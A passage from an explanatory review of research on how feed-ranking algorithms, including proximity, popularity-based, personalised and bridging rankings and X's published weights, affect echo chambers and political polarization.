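Pockets like these formed more easily in highly clustered networks, where a user's friends are often friends with each other. There, opinions sorted into like-minded neighbourhoods even though the overall split stayed at 50–50. When A started at 20%, neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of A users became about a hundred times as common as at the start. Clustering mattered more than the ordering, since random and newest-first feeds also produced these pockets. With timelines of only five posts, those two feeds produced stronger pockets than the preference-based feed did. In networks with little clustering, the preference-based feed still formed a few small pockets if users had similar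 numbers of friends. If a few users had very many friends, they kept opposing posts in circulation and the pockets didn't form.

Nudging had by far the largest effect. When the platform replaced a tenth of each user's posts, typically two out of 20, with posts supporting A, the 20% minority holding A became the majority within about 150 steps, and almost everyone held A by step 500. With only one promoted post in 20, the preference-based feed took longer to convert the population than random or newest-first feeds, especially in clustered networks, because echo chambers of like-minded neighbours shielded their members.

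The size of the nudging effect depends heavily on the model's rules. A user surrounded by B posts always has some chance of switching to A, but once everyone holds A, no B posts remain and nobody can switch back. Perra and Rocha acknowledge that their simulated users, unlike real people, don't resist persuasion. They also leave out unfollowing, which they expect would strengthen opinion bubbles.

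### Segregation before polarization

Zhao and colleagues combine a changing network with several recommenders, which lets them study the order in which things go wrong. They compare three ways of choosing the ten recommended posts:

- The random recommender picks from all posts by accounts the agent doesn't follow.
- The structure-based recommender picks recent posts from the accounts that share the most neighbours with the agent, like a "people you may know" feature.
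- The opinion-based recommender picks the posts closest to the agent's own position, which is proximity ranking in its pure form.

They set the tolerance at 0.45 because, in tests with other values, societies tended to split into two camps at around 0.4. They then ran 1,024 combinations of settings 36 times each, varying how strongly agents respond to posts, how often they unfollow and how often they repost. These runs compared the structure-based and opinion-based recommenders. The random recommender was mainly a baseline in smaller tests.

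The homophily index is the share of follows in a society that connect agents within tolerance of each other, corrected for chance in the same way as the Coleman index. The polarization index compares the distances between all pairs of agents with those in a random society and in a fully clustered one. A "subjective" version does the same for pairs connected by a follow, so it measures how uniform each agent's surroundings are.

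The pathway index measures whether segregation or polarization comes first. It adds up each rise in polarization, weighted by how segregated the network already is at the time. The index is 1 if the network splits completely before opinions do, and 0 if opinions split completely while the network is still mixed. The results fell into two groups with a gap near 0.6, so the researchers used that value to separate "segregation before polarization" from "polarization before segregation".

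Which path a society takes depends on how quickly agents change their opinions compared with how quickly they change whom they follow. In two of the paper's examples, agents have a 2.5% chance of replacing a discordant account at each step. With an influence of 0.05, an agent covers 90% of the distance to a fixed attracting point in about 45 steps, long enough for roughly one replacement. Opinions therefore settle into camps while the network is still mixed. With an influence of 0.005, covering the same distance takes about 460 steps, long enough for eleven or twelve replacements. An agent starts with only about nine accounts outside its tolerance, so it can replace all of them before its opinion settles.

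The opinion-based recommender pushed societies towards early segregation when influence and unfollowing were about equally strong. This fits the calculation for the agent at −0.9, since a feed of near-identical posts slows opinion change while continually supplying like-minded accounts to follow. In some societies where influence was much stronger than unfollowing, however, the recommender led to early polarization instead.

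### Unfollowing, reposts and closed triads

In societies on the segregation-first path, the opinion-based recommender led agents to unfollow others, and so isolate themselves, 32% earlier than the structure-based one did, relative to the time each society took to settle.

Reposting increased the number of unfollows on the segregation-first path by 34% and made them happen 41% later on average. Suppose an agent at 0.1 follows someone at 0.4, whose own posts are well within the agent's tolerance. If that person reposts something at 0.7, which is acceptable to them but 0.6 away from the agent, the agent may unfollow them. Societies on this path nearly always ended in consensus without reposting, but a significant share ended in two or more camps with it.

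The researchers also counted closed triads, in which A follows both B and C, and B follows C. They treat these as the smallest unit of an echo chamber, because everything C posts can reach A twice. Closed triads were more common on the segregation-first path, and the size of the gap depended on the design of the platform:

| Condition | Extra closed triads on the segregation-first path |
|---|---|
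| Structure-based recommender | 17% |
| Opinion-based recommender | 123% |
| No reposting | 32% |
| Reposting allowed | 98% |

On the segregation-first path, the opinion-based recommender produced 7% more closed triads than the structure-based one, even though structure-based recommendation should produce many because it favours accounts that share neighbours with the agent. In a separate test, structure-based recommendation produced 60% more closed triads than random recommendation did.

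If the gaps in the table are relative to the polarization-first path, the opinion-based recommender must have produced only a little over half as many closed triads as the structure-based one on that path (1.07 × 1.17 / 2.23 ≈ 0.56), so it is not worse everywhere. Closed triads are an imperfect measure of an echo chamber, since three friends with different politics also form a closed triad.

### When the recommender matters less

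Other results in the same paper weaken the case against proximity ranking. Zhao and colleagues calculated the average pull on an agent at each point of the opinion scale and used it to draw a landscape whose valleys are the positions where opinions settle. They did this for a society with evenly spread opinions, one in consensus and one split into two camps. In each society, all three recommenders gave nearly identical landscapes. Where opinions move therefore seems to depend mostly on their current distribution. But the calculation takes that distribution as given, and a recommender could still change it over time.

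Clusters also formed without biased recommendation. The paper's main illustrations of both paths use the random recommender. In one such run, with no reposting, agents formed two camps and settled after 351 steps. With the opinion-based recommender and otherwise identical settings, agents also formed two camps, but the camps took 605 steps to settle and had less contact with each other.

In the same random-recommendation society, allowing agents to repost 10% of the time caused the two camps to merge, although this took 3,254 steps. A few posts from the other side kept drawing the camps together until they were close enough to merge. Reposting can therefore split or reunite a society, depending on how quickly agents unfollow and how readily they change their minds.

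Opinion-based feeds also did better in societies that ended in consensus. Many of these societies split temporarily, and the researchers measured the severity of the split by adding up every rise and fall in the polarization index. A total of 2 means that the society polarized completely and then recovered. Opinion-based feeds produced lower totals than structure-based ones, except where influence was much stronger than unfollowing. This may be because opinion-based feeds slow changes in agents' opinions, making agents less likely to leave the middle ground before the sides have met.

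Based on these results, the researchers propose that platforms change recommenders as a debate develops, using opinion-based recommendation with fewer reposts early on to encourage consensus, and link-based recommendation later to loosen a rigid network. The proposal isn't ready for use. As they acknowledge, the pathway index can be calculated only after a society has stopped changing, which is too late to intervene. They also haven't fitted the model to real platform data. Its tolerance is set close to the point where societies tip from consensus to division, so small changes may matter more in the model than elsewhere. Its starting network has no hubs, which in Perra and Rocha's simulations made like-minded pockets less likely. Other researchers have replaced the fixed update rule with simulations in which language models generate the users' behavior, which brings different problems.

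### Why a platform might choose proximity

A platform doesn't need a political motive to rank by proximity. In *Feed for Good?*, Risco and Lleonart-Anguix (2024) use a model of how people scroll to argue that a platform trying to maximise engagement will show each user the most similar people first.

Users in the model want to know some fact, such as how effective a vaccine is. Each starts with a private estimate, posts a message about it and then reads other users' messages. After each post, the user either keeps scrolling or leaves, and is more likely to continue the more pleasure they have had so far:

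pleasure = a × posts read − b × (distance between one's message and one's real view)² − (1 − b) × average (distance from others' messages)²

Here a and b are constants, with b between 0 and 1. Users enjoy reading and dislike misrepresenting themselves and encountering disagreement. Learning the truth also helps them make a later decision, but this benefit doesn't affect how long they scroll. Risco and Lleonart-Anguix treat scrolling as a habit that users don't control.

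The platform earns more when users read more posts. It doesn't see users' estimates or read their messages, but it knows from past data how strongly any two users' views are correlated. The model also assumes that there is only one platform, that all its users are connected to each other, and that no user knows whether their own view is extreme. Because of the last assumption, users expect others to agree with them on average, so they have no reason to misstate their opinions and they post what they believe.

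The platform can then affect pleasure only through disagreement, so it minimises the expected squared distance between the reader and each author. If all users' estimates are equally precise, with an error variance of 1, this distance is 2 × (1 − correlation), so ranking by engagement is the same as ranking by similarity.

| Correlation between reader and author | Expected squared distance | Reader's remaining uncertainty after one post (1 before reading) |
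|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| −0.9 | 3.8 | 0.05 |

This ranking is the reverse of ordering posts by how much each one would teach the reader. A like-minded author tends to make the same mistakes as the reader, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. An author with opposite errors is far more informative, because the two errors nearly cancel out.

This gets worse as a platform grows, because the algorithm can find authors ever closer to the reader, until they are nearly identical to the reader and the reader learns almost nothing from them. In older models of social learning, larger groups usually learn better. On a small platform, the closest feed can be more informative than some random feeds. In the paper's four-person example, it leaves the reader with an uncertainty of 0.58, against 0.68 for one possible random feed, because its two authors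 resemble the reader but not each other and so provide more information together.

Risco and Lleonart-Anguix also make the stronger claim that the platform shows users more similarity than they would want even if they cared only about pleasure. They argue that a user who knows their own estimate would enjoy reading someone with strongly opposite errors as much as someone with strongly similar ones. This appears to be a mistake. Suppose one user's error is always the exact opposite of another's. A user who doesn't know the truth doesn't know their own error either, so they can't predict the other's message. Yet the paper's formula implies that they expect to agree perfectly. Under the paper's own assumptions, the user's expected disagreement is the same 2 × (1 − correlation) that the platform minimises. Users in the model would still want more variety than they get, but only because they value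 learning and the platform doesn't.

This affects the two economists' proposed remedy, the "breaking-echo-chambers" algorithm, which keeps the similarity ranking but puts the user with the most opposed views at the top of each feed. They conclude that, on a very large platform, this lets readers learn the truth without more disagreement. The gain in learning holds, since one post from a person with opposite errors is enough to correct the reader's own. Disagreement does rise slightly, because a perfectly opposed author has an expected squared distance of 4, which adds about 0.13 to the average of a 30-post feed. But in this model people decide whether to leave after every post. If the opposing post comes first, it accounts for all the disagreement the reader has felt so far, and the reader is most likely to leave at that point. A lower position would preserve much of the benefit with less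 risk to engagement, although readers who leave early would miss the post.

The paper also recognises that users may dismiss a source they see as completely opposed, and that the platform has no reason to adopt the algorithm voluntarily. Experiments with boosting opposing content have tested how real users respond. Platforms reintroduced chronological feeds after the European Union's Digital Services Act required an option without profiling, but Risco and Lleonart-Anguix do not think such a feed would be enough. Users would learn more from it on a large platform, but those who mainly want to enjoy scrolling would still prefer the similarity feed.

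Their preferred solution is to let users follow friends across competing platforms, much as people with different email providers can write to each other. Users could then leave a platform without losing their contacts, so platforms would have to compete on the quality of their feeds. That competition would reward the feeds users like best, and people who care little about learning may still prefer an echo chamber.

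The result that similar people are ranked first also depends on the assumption that disagreement drives users away. If some people stay longer to argue with posts that anger them, a feed that maximises engagement would sometimes show them opposing views.

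## Ranking by popularity and ideology together

A feed can combine popularity with politics in at least two ways. It can score each post by adding its popularity to its closeness to the viewer's politics, or it can keep a separate popularity count for each political group, so that a viewer's list depends mainly on what people on their own side have clicked. Both methods tend to put popular posts from the viewer's side at the top, but they treat posts that appeal across party lines differently.

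### Adding closeness to popularity

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks*, uses an additive score to rank posts in simulated societies of 100 AI agents, whose opinions run from −3 to +3:

score = [1.0 × (1 − distance ÷ 6) + 0.5 × (1 + β × likes + freshness)] × follow boost

Distance is the gap between the viewer's and the author's opinions on the post's topic. β is the weight of each like. Freshness drops by one point per round until it reaches zero. The follow boost is a multiplier above 1 for posts by accounts the viewer follows.

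Popularity can outweigh closeness even though its weight is half as large, because the closeness term never exceeds 1 while likes can accumulate without limit. Being one round newer raises a post's score by 0.5, as much as having an author three points closer on the opinion scale. For a viewer at +3, a neutral author's new post therefore ties with a post from the previous round by an author at +3, all else equal. If β were 0.1, 20 extra likes would make up for the largest possible disagreement. Such a feed behaves like proximity ranking among posts of the same age with few likes, and like popularity ranking once some posts get many likes. To keep the mix stable, a designer has to put both terms on the same scale, for example by measuring popularity from 0 to 1.

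The closeness term uses the same private opinions as the study's echo-chamber measures, so it could have produced the segregation by itself. To check, Bin Tareaf reran ten versions of the society, each with a different mix of agent personalities, without that term. Of 36 effects of personality on polarization and segregation, 33 kept their direction, and the order of the effects was nearly identical (a rank correlation of 0.975).

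This check offers only limited reassurance about closeness ranking. It tests whether differences between societies remain when the closeness term is removed, so it would not detect an effect that made every society more segregated by the same amount. The term may also have had little influence to begin with, because freshness and likes easily outweigh it.

A real platform can't read users' private opinions. Bin Tareaf also tried a feed that used each agent's most recently posted stance, which a platform could build. But many real users never post about politics, and clicks are much easier to collect.

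### Counting each side's clicks separately

The second method needs no estimate of a post's politics. The platform keeps one popularity count per group of users, in which a member's click counts as 1 and an outsider's click counts as 1 − λ (lambda), where λ runs from 0 to 1. At λ = 0 everyone shares one list, and at λ = 1 each group's list depends only on its own clicks.

Take the platform with 60 left and 40 right users who choose their own side 80% of the time. Left posts get 48 clicks from left users and 8 from right users, while right posts get 12 and 32. In the list for right users, the totals are:

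left posts: 8 + 48 × (1 − λ)

right posts: 32 + 12 × (1 − λ)

Right posts lead when 24 is greater than 36 × (1 − λ), which means when λ is greater than 1/3.

| λ | Right users' list: left posts | Right users' list: right posts | Left users' list: left posts | Left users' list: right posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 44 | 56 | 44 |
| 1/3 | 40 | 40 | 53 | 33 |
| 1/2 | 32 | 38 | 52 | 28 |
| 1 | 8 | 32 | 48 | 12 |

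Left posts rank first in the left users' list at every value of λ. Personalisation reorders only the minority's list, because the shared list already put the majority's preferred posts first.

Exposure changes abruptly at λ = 1/3. Just below that value, right users still see all five left posts first and give them about 28% of their clicks, as they do with a shared list. Just above it, the order reverses and the share drops to 14%. Posts on a real platform differ in appeal, so they would swap places at different values of λ and the change would be smoother.

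More generally, the threshold is one minus the ratio of the smaller group's size to the larger's. It doesn't depend on how partisan the clicks are, as long as both sides are equally partisan. The threshold is 0.04 for a 51–49 split and 0.89 for a 90–10 split. A platform that sets λ to 0.5 would therefore give two nearly equal parties separate feeds, while a 10% minority would still see the majority's posts first. The threshold also depends on how often each side clicks, and it falls to zero if right users in the example click 1.5 times as often as left users.

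The two methods rank a post differently when it appeals to the other side. Suppose a left-wing author criticises the left and many right-wing users click on the post. An additive score penalises the post in right-wing users' feeds because its author is ideologically distant from them, whereas separate click counts move it up. Separate counts can therefore increase cross-cutting exposure, although the posts they bring across may mostly confirm what readers already think. Separate counts also cannot help rank a new post until somebody clicks on it, while an additive score can place it immediately.

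### A model of clicks and likes

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026), by D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, uses an experiment with people to test a ranking that combines separate counts with an extra reward for likes and shares. The team includes the three researchers behind the few-get-richer result. Their model adapts the theory by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio so that an experiment can measure each of its parts.

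Users and news items each have one of five stances, from −2 (extreme left) to +2 (extreme right). A list contains ten items, two for each stance. The chance that a user clicks on an item is proportional to

β^(10 − rank) × C

Here β is the position-bias ratio (1.09), and C is how often users of that stance choose items of the item's stance when position plays no role. Suppose an extreme-right user has a C of 30% for extreme-right items and 17.5% for each other stance. An extreme-right item is then 1.71 times as attractive to that user as a centrist one. If the centrist item is second and the extreme-right one eighth, the centrist item's position gives it an advantage of 1.09⁶, or 1.68, so the user is about equally likely to choose either. If the two items swap places, the extreme-right one becomes 2.9 times as likely to get the click. A mild position bias can therefore cancel a mild political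 preference or reinforce it, depending on the ranking.

After clicking, the user may like or share the item. The platform then adds points to the item's score in each of three lists, for left, centre and right users:

| Who clicks | Click only | Click plus like or share |
|---|---|---|
| A member of the list's group | 1 | 1 + η |
| Someone outside the group | 1 − λ | (1 − λ) × (1 + η) |

As in the theory by Germano and colleagues, η sets the extra reward for a like or share. At η = 0, ten clicks are worth ten points however many people liked the item. At η = 100, a click with a like is worth 101 points, so ten clicks score 310 with three likes and 510 with five. An item with 100 clicks and no likes scores 100, one point less than an item with one click and one like. The ranking is then practically a count of likes. This gives people with the strongest views more influence over what everyone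 in their group sees, because they like and share the most.

### Calibration and simulation

The researchers first measured how people behave when the ranking doesn't react to them. In May and June 2025 they recruited 432 US residents, balanced by gender and party, through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in studies. The topics were gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. For each topic, participants stated their position and then saw ten news stories in random order, each with a headline and a left, centre or right label. They clicked on exactly one story, read it and reported whether they would like or share it on social media. All ten stories in a list covered the same event, so participants couldn't choose a story because its event interested them more.

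If people chose at random, 20% would choose their own stance. Centrists did so about twice as often, and people at the extremes about 1.5 times as often. According to an appendix, many participants who called themselves moderate in general took a strong position on particular topics. The people who supply most of the likes on vaccination stories therefore need not be extreme in general.

The team then used these measurements in simulations, running each combination of λ and η 1,000 times with 250 simulated users per run. They tracked two outcomes. Audience extremism is how far the items people click are from the centre, on average. Audience polarization is the average stance of the items right users click minus the average for left users. Both rose steadily with λ and with η.

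Personalisation had a larger effect than rewarding likes, especially on polarization. On all four topics, full personalisation with no reward for likes (λ = 1, η = 0) produced more polarization than a full reward with no personalisation (λ = 0, η = 100). The two settings produced about equal extremism on gender policies and vaccination, but personalisation produced more on immigration and climate change. Combining full personalisation with the full reward produced the most polarization and extremism on every topic.

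In the model, when an item rises in a shared list, it rises for both left and right users, so position bias pulls both groups' clicks in the same direction. Rewarding likes can still widen the gap between them by raising the extreme items on both sides. With separate lists, position bias pulls the two groups in opposite directions, and the gap widens even without any likes.

### Twenty-four live rankings

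In the main experiment, 1,534 new participants used rankings that changed in response to their behaviour. D'Ignazi and colleagues compared a neutral setting (λ = 0, η = 0) with one that combined full personalisation with a strong reward for likes (λ = 1, η = 100). They ran three independent copies of each setting for each of the four topics, 24 rankings in total. Each ranking started in random order and updated after each of its roughly 253 participants. From each ranking, they dropped roughly the first 50 interactions, which still depended on the random start, and analysed the last 200.

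The average positions of the items, where 1 is the top of the list, changed as follows:

| Ranking | Extreme left | Moderate left | Centre | Moderate right | Extreme right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, shared by everyone | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Personalised, left users | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Personalised, centre users | 5.9 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Personalised, right users | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

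The neutral ranking favoured centrist news, which had an average rank of 2.4. Left items also ranked above right ones, probably because the participants in the calibration stage leaned slightly left. As in the example with 60 left and 40 right users, the shared list suited right users least, so personalisation changed their list most. Extreme-right items rose by 4.5 places for right users, while extreme-left items rose by 1.9 places for left users. Centrist news fell to an average rank of 3.9 for left users and 5.5 for right users.

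Left- and right-leaning participants clicked on extreme items from their own side about 20% more than under the neutral ranking, and on centrist items about 15–20% less. Centrist participants showed no significant change. Position bias alone could explain effects of about this size. If a click becomes 1.09 times as likely with each place an item moves up, the observed moves would make an extreme-right item 47% more likely to get a click from a right-leaning user, and an extreme-left item 18% more likely to get one from a left-leaning user, than an item that stayed in place.

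Extremism rose on all four topics, and the rise was statistically significant on all but climate change. Polarization rose on every topic except gender policies, where the simulations had predicted a strong response. Overall, the simulated and experimental results matched closely, with a correlation of 0.88 for both outcomes across the eight combinations of topic and setting. Some of that agreement arises because certain topics were more polarized than others under either ranking, so the correlation is a weaker test of the predicted effect of ranking than its size suggests.

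### How far the experiment reaches

In the experiment, the combined setting changed what people clicked on. The experiment can't show whether personalisation or the reward for likes was responsible, because it tested only two of the four corner settings on people. The finding that personalisation matters more rests on the simulations, which did not match the result for gender policies.

The study also used only three rankings per topic and setting, which is a small number when early luck can have a lasting effect. The music experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts used eight. With three rankings on each side, even a perfect separation between the two settings gives a one-sided p-value of 1/20, which isn't below the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers therefore tested individual clicks, although each click depends on an order that earlier clicks produced. They got the same pattern of significance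 after grouping clicks into blocks of 10 to 50, but earlier blocks in a ranking still affect later ones. The most reassuring result is that extremism rose on all four topics.

The study measured what participants consumed but not whether their beliefs changed, and a short session would be unlikely to change them much. Each participant saw only one list per topic, so the feedback came entirely from other people, and no one's feed adapted to their own earlier clicks on that topic.

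Conditions were also artificial in that participants had to click on something, their likes were hypothetical, and every list was about contested news. The researchers suggest that the effect may be stronger on real platforms, which also use signals such as comments. It could just as well be weaker, since politics is a small part of most people's feeds. An η of 100 is also a large reward, and the simulated effects shrink as η falls.

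### Facebook's 2018 change

The experiment grouped people by the stance they declared. Platforms rarely ask users for their stance, but they can use other information in a similar way. Facebook used friendship. Its "Meaningful Social Interactions" update of January 2018 gave more weight to comments, shares and reactions, which D'Ignazi and colleagues interpret as a higher η. It also gave less weight to interactions from strangers, small pages and groups whose members weren't the user's friends, which they interpret as a higher λ.

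A user's friends only roughly match their political side. If they matched exactly, the multiplier of 0.3 to 0.5 that Facebook applied to reactions from non-friends would correspond to a λ of 0.5 to 0.7, well above the threshold of 1/3 in the 60/40 example. But most people have a few hundred friends at most, some of whom disagree with them, and Facebook also discounted reactions from strangers who shared their politics. How far the update separated left and right feeds therefore depended on how politically similar friends were and how many strangers reacted to a post.

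Facebook changed both settings together. If the simulations are right, giving strangers less weight should have done more to divide what the two sides read, while rewarding comments and shares made extreme posts more visible to everyone.

### Learning a user's politics from clicks

A platform can also infer a user's politics from behaviour, without using friendships. Suppose a model sees only clicks on the 60/40 platform and tries to predict each user's next one. For a new user, it would give a 44% chance that the next click goes to a right post, because that is the platform's average. If the first click goes to a right post, the best prediction rises to 64%. It rises to 75% after a second such click and 79% after a third, just short of the 80% the model would predict if the user had declared their party.

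This calculation assumes that the model can tell right posts from left ones, but it can also get that information from clicks. About 73% of the clicks on right posts come from right users, and 86% of the clicks on left posts come from left users. People who click on one right post therefore tend to click on others, and a model that detects such patterns will separate the posts into two clusters without any labels. Within each cluster it still ranks the more appealing posts higher, so the ranking combines popularity and ideological closeness without being designed to.

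*The Interaction between Political Typology and Filter Bubbles in News Recommendation Algorithms* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2021) tests this in simulations with real articles. The researchers collected about 900,000 articles from 41 outlets, rated from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative). They drew a politically balanced sample of 40,000 and sorted it into 14 topics. They then simulated 100 users for each of nine political types that the Pew Research Center had identified in surveys. Some types have mixed views, such as "devout and diverse" voters, who lean right on abortion but left on race, welfare and health care.

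Each user saw 1,000 recommended articles one at a time and liked or disliked each according to fixed preferences, and the recommender updated after every response. The team compared several recommenders:

- A content-based recommender learned which words appeared in the articles that each user liked.
- A collaborative filtering recommender looked for users with similar histories and recommended what those users had liked.
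- An "oracle" knew each user's true preferences. The researchers tuned it to get the same click rate as the recommender they were comparing it with, so that any remaining difference came from what the recommender had learned wrongly.

Neither learning recommender had data on the articles' stances, yet both gave users articles that fitted their politics. "Country first" conservatives, for example, received articles with an average stance score of nearly +1 and clicked on more than 60% of them. Users with more extreme preferences got less varied feeds and clicked more than moderates, who were harder to satisfy.

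Articles about immigration use distinctive language, with "illegal" and "alien" more common on the right and "undocumented" on the left. The content-based recommender quickly learned which language users preferred. Users liked its recommendations, so it recommended more of the same, and country-first conservatives ended up with 113 more very conservative immigration articles than the oracle gave them. Collaborative filtering showed these users too few such articles, because it grouped them with other conservatives who were less hard-line on immigration.

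Both recommenders served users with mixed views worst. They gave Devout and Diverse users too few left-leaning articles on race, welfare and health care. Collaborative filtering did so because it grouped them with consistent conservatives. The content-based recommender did so because it relied on words that occur across topics. "Baby", for instance, is more common in right-leaning articles on both abortion and health care, so users who liked conservative articles about abortion also got conservative articles about health care. Opportunity Democrats, another mixed group, drifted towards the typical left-leaning line in the same way.

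Learned ideology therefore differs from the closeness term in a formula. A recommender that learns from behaviour can favour posts near the typical position of the camp it has placed the viewer in, even when the viewer's own position is different. If readers' views then follow what they read, mixed views could become rarer, but the simulation kept preferences fixed, so it can't test this.

Neutral articles shared more vocabulary with left-leaning articles than with right-leaning ones, so the content-based recommender could more easily identify the articles right-leaning users wanted. Those users got more extreme feeds and clicked more than left-leaning users did. The difference disappeared with collaborative filtering and with the oracle, which suggests, as Liu and colleagues conjecture, that the wording of the news caused it rather than the users' preferences.

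The simulation is good evidence that a recommender can pick up political leanings without labels. It is weaker evidence of how strongly real recommenders do so, because the simulated users liked articles based only on topic and stance. Real readers also care about writing style, celebrities and whether they have time to read. The recommenders were also simple, and newer models that use a reader's whole history might handle mixed views better.

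### What X's published code shows

X's feed works on this principle at a much larger scale. PPC Land reported that the code X published in January 2026 replaced hand-made ranking features with engagement predictions. Any political leaning in the scores therefore has to come mainly from those predictions.

On 13 August 2026 X published the weights it uses in production. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists them, including these:

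| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Opening the post | 0.4 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote or sending the post by direct message | 5 |
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have taken it. X's developers explained this the day after some readers wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. On average, a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to have any effect.

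The weights are the same for everyone, but the probabilities are not. An invented example shows how one post about gun control can receive very different scores, using only the weights for likes, replies and "not interested":

| Viewer | Like | Reply | "Not interested" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the post | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.057 |
| Disagrees and scrolls past | 1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | −0.201 |
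| Disagrees and likes to argue | 1% | 5% | 0.2% | 0.169 |

For the second viewer, the feed behaves like proximity ranking and pushes the post down. The post ranks higher for the third viewer than for the one who agrees with it. In the general score, w₂ is positive for one user and negative for another, although X set neither value, so predicted engagement is not the same as political closeness. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that found that X's feed treated outrage as interest. A user who sees many hostile posts from the other side has cross-cutting exposure, but it is unlikely to improve relations.

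The weights also give a rough idea of X's η. In August a like added 1.25 times as much as opening the post, and a reply added 12.5 times as much. Those rewards are far below the 100 in the experiment, although copying a link came closer, at 50. They also change often. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the newest code in early December 2026 by Mick, a user who studies each release with the help of the AI model Claude, gives 0.708 for a like and 0.274 for opening a post. A like therefore adds about 2.6 times as much as opening the post, roughly double the August ratio. The penalty for "not interested" grew in four steps from −43.2 to −55.72 over the same months. The newest code also labels posts that fish for replies and may remove their points for replies, but Mick couldn't confirm that this is live, because one switch isn't in the public code.

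The weight of a reply relative to a repost has fallen since Twitter first published its formula in 2023. According to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, a reply was then worth 27 reposts, and a reply that the author answered was worth 75. In August 2026 an ordinary reply was worth five reposts. The lower weight should reduce the advantage of posts that start arguments, if people still reply at the same rate. X has also built a 70% cut for posts from strangers that attract many reposts relative to their likes, a pattern its code labels "negativity", but Mick found the cut switched off.

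### Similar users and followed accounts

X's code also contains something close to λ. Antipov reports that, according to comments in the code, a reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly. This resembles a separate popularity count with a soft boundary, in which a click counts for more when the person who made it is more like the viewer. X does not define the groups by party. But if supporters of the same party like the same politicians and read the same outlets, the groups will follow party lines on political posts. On other posts, they may follow age or a favourite football team.

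The same idea affects which posts enter the inventory. To find posts by strangers, X uses its Phoenix model and SimClusters, an older Twitter system that groups accounts into communities by who follows them and assigns posts to those communities by who likes them. A post that is popular in one community can therefore reach its other members without spreading through the rest of the platform. On Mick's reading, a post's first like and its 32nd each give strangers another way to find it.

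X's ranking also depends on whom the user follows. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, so such a post needs a predicted score a third higher to rank equally. Because people tend to follow others who share their politics, the rule favours the user's own side without measuring ideology. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals* that in July 2026 X also began prioritising posts from accounts that follow the user back. Mutual followers are probably more alike than people linked by a one-way follow, since many people follow politicians and journalists they disagree with. If so, the change gives ideology more influence on the ranking, even though its stated aim is to show people more from accounts they know.

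Other parts of the code work in the opposite direction. X reduces the scores of further posts by the same author, down to a quarter of the original, and a final step reorders the feed so that neighbouring posts are less alike. These measures should stop a single account from dominating the feed, but they may do little for political diversity, because different authors can make different points for the same side.

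X may soon change what counts as engagement. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports that the company is developing models that better predict how long people will view a post and whether they will finish reading it. If moderates read to the end as often as partisans do, rewarding reading time would work like a lower η, because it would reduce the influence of the people who like and share the most. It would not lower λ, because the model would still predict each user's reading from the behaviour of similar users. If anger keeps people reading, any reduction in extremism could also disappear.

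None of this shows how much X's model has learned about politics. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* questioned whether releasing part of the code would bring clarity, since the role of Grok, the AI model from Musk's company xAI, in prioritising posts remained unclear. The August release also included the code that trains the production model, but it supplies synthetic data and smaller configurations for outside experiments. Any political information would be in the numbers the model learned from real users' histories. X has also offered a pre-trained model since May 2026, with a program that runs the search for posts and the ranking from end to end. Researchers could give it invented histories that differ only in political likes and compare the resulting feeds.

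## Ranking that favours approval across political camps

A platform that can tell which users think alike can show them more of what they already agree with, as proximity ranking does. It can also use the same data to find posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Three rules aim for more political variety, and they are easy to confuse:

- Out-party boosting moves posts by the other side up each viewer's feed, like a negative w₂ in the general score.
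- Audience-diversity weighting makes a post's popularity count for more when the people who click on it differ in their politics.
- Bridging ranking favours what Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, call "diverse approval", meaning approval from opposing camps.

Suppose a platform has two camps of equal size, and two posts get these likes:

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Likes from left users | 95 | 35 |
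| Likes from right users | 5 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |
| Smaller of the two | 5 | 25 |
| Geometric mean, √(left × right) | 21.8 | 29.6 |

A ranks first by total likes, but B ranks first on both measures of approval across camps. To overtake B on the geometric mean, A would need either more than 80 extra likes from the left or only five from the right. Ranking by the geometric mean therefore rewards authors for winning over the camp that likes them least.

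*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes two common formulas for scoring approval across groups, the lowest approval rate in any group and the product of the groups' rates. With two groups, the product gives the same order as the geometric mean. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) applied the lowest-rate formula to statements by Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders.

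The other two rules can favour quite different posts. If a left-wing author had written both A and B, out-party boosting would lift them equally in right-wing users' feeds, so A would keep its lead even though those users barely like it. Audience-diversity weighting depends on who clicks, so a post could count as having a diverse audience even if right-wing users opened it only to leave angry replies.

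### Whether opposing views backfire

Out-party boosting is the simplest of the three rules, but a 2018 Twitter experiment made many researchers wary of it. The sociologist Chris Bail and colleagues offered Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter regularly money to follow a bot for a month. The bot reposted messages from politicians, commentators, media organisations and non-profit groups on the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal bot became substantially more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative bot became slightly more liberal, but the change was not statistically significant.

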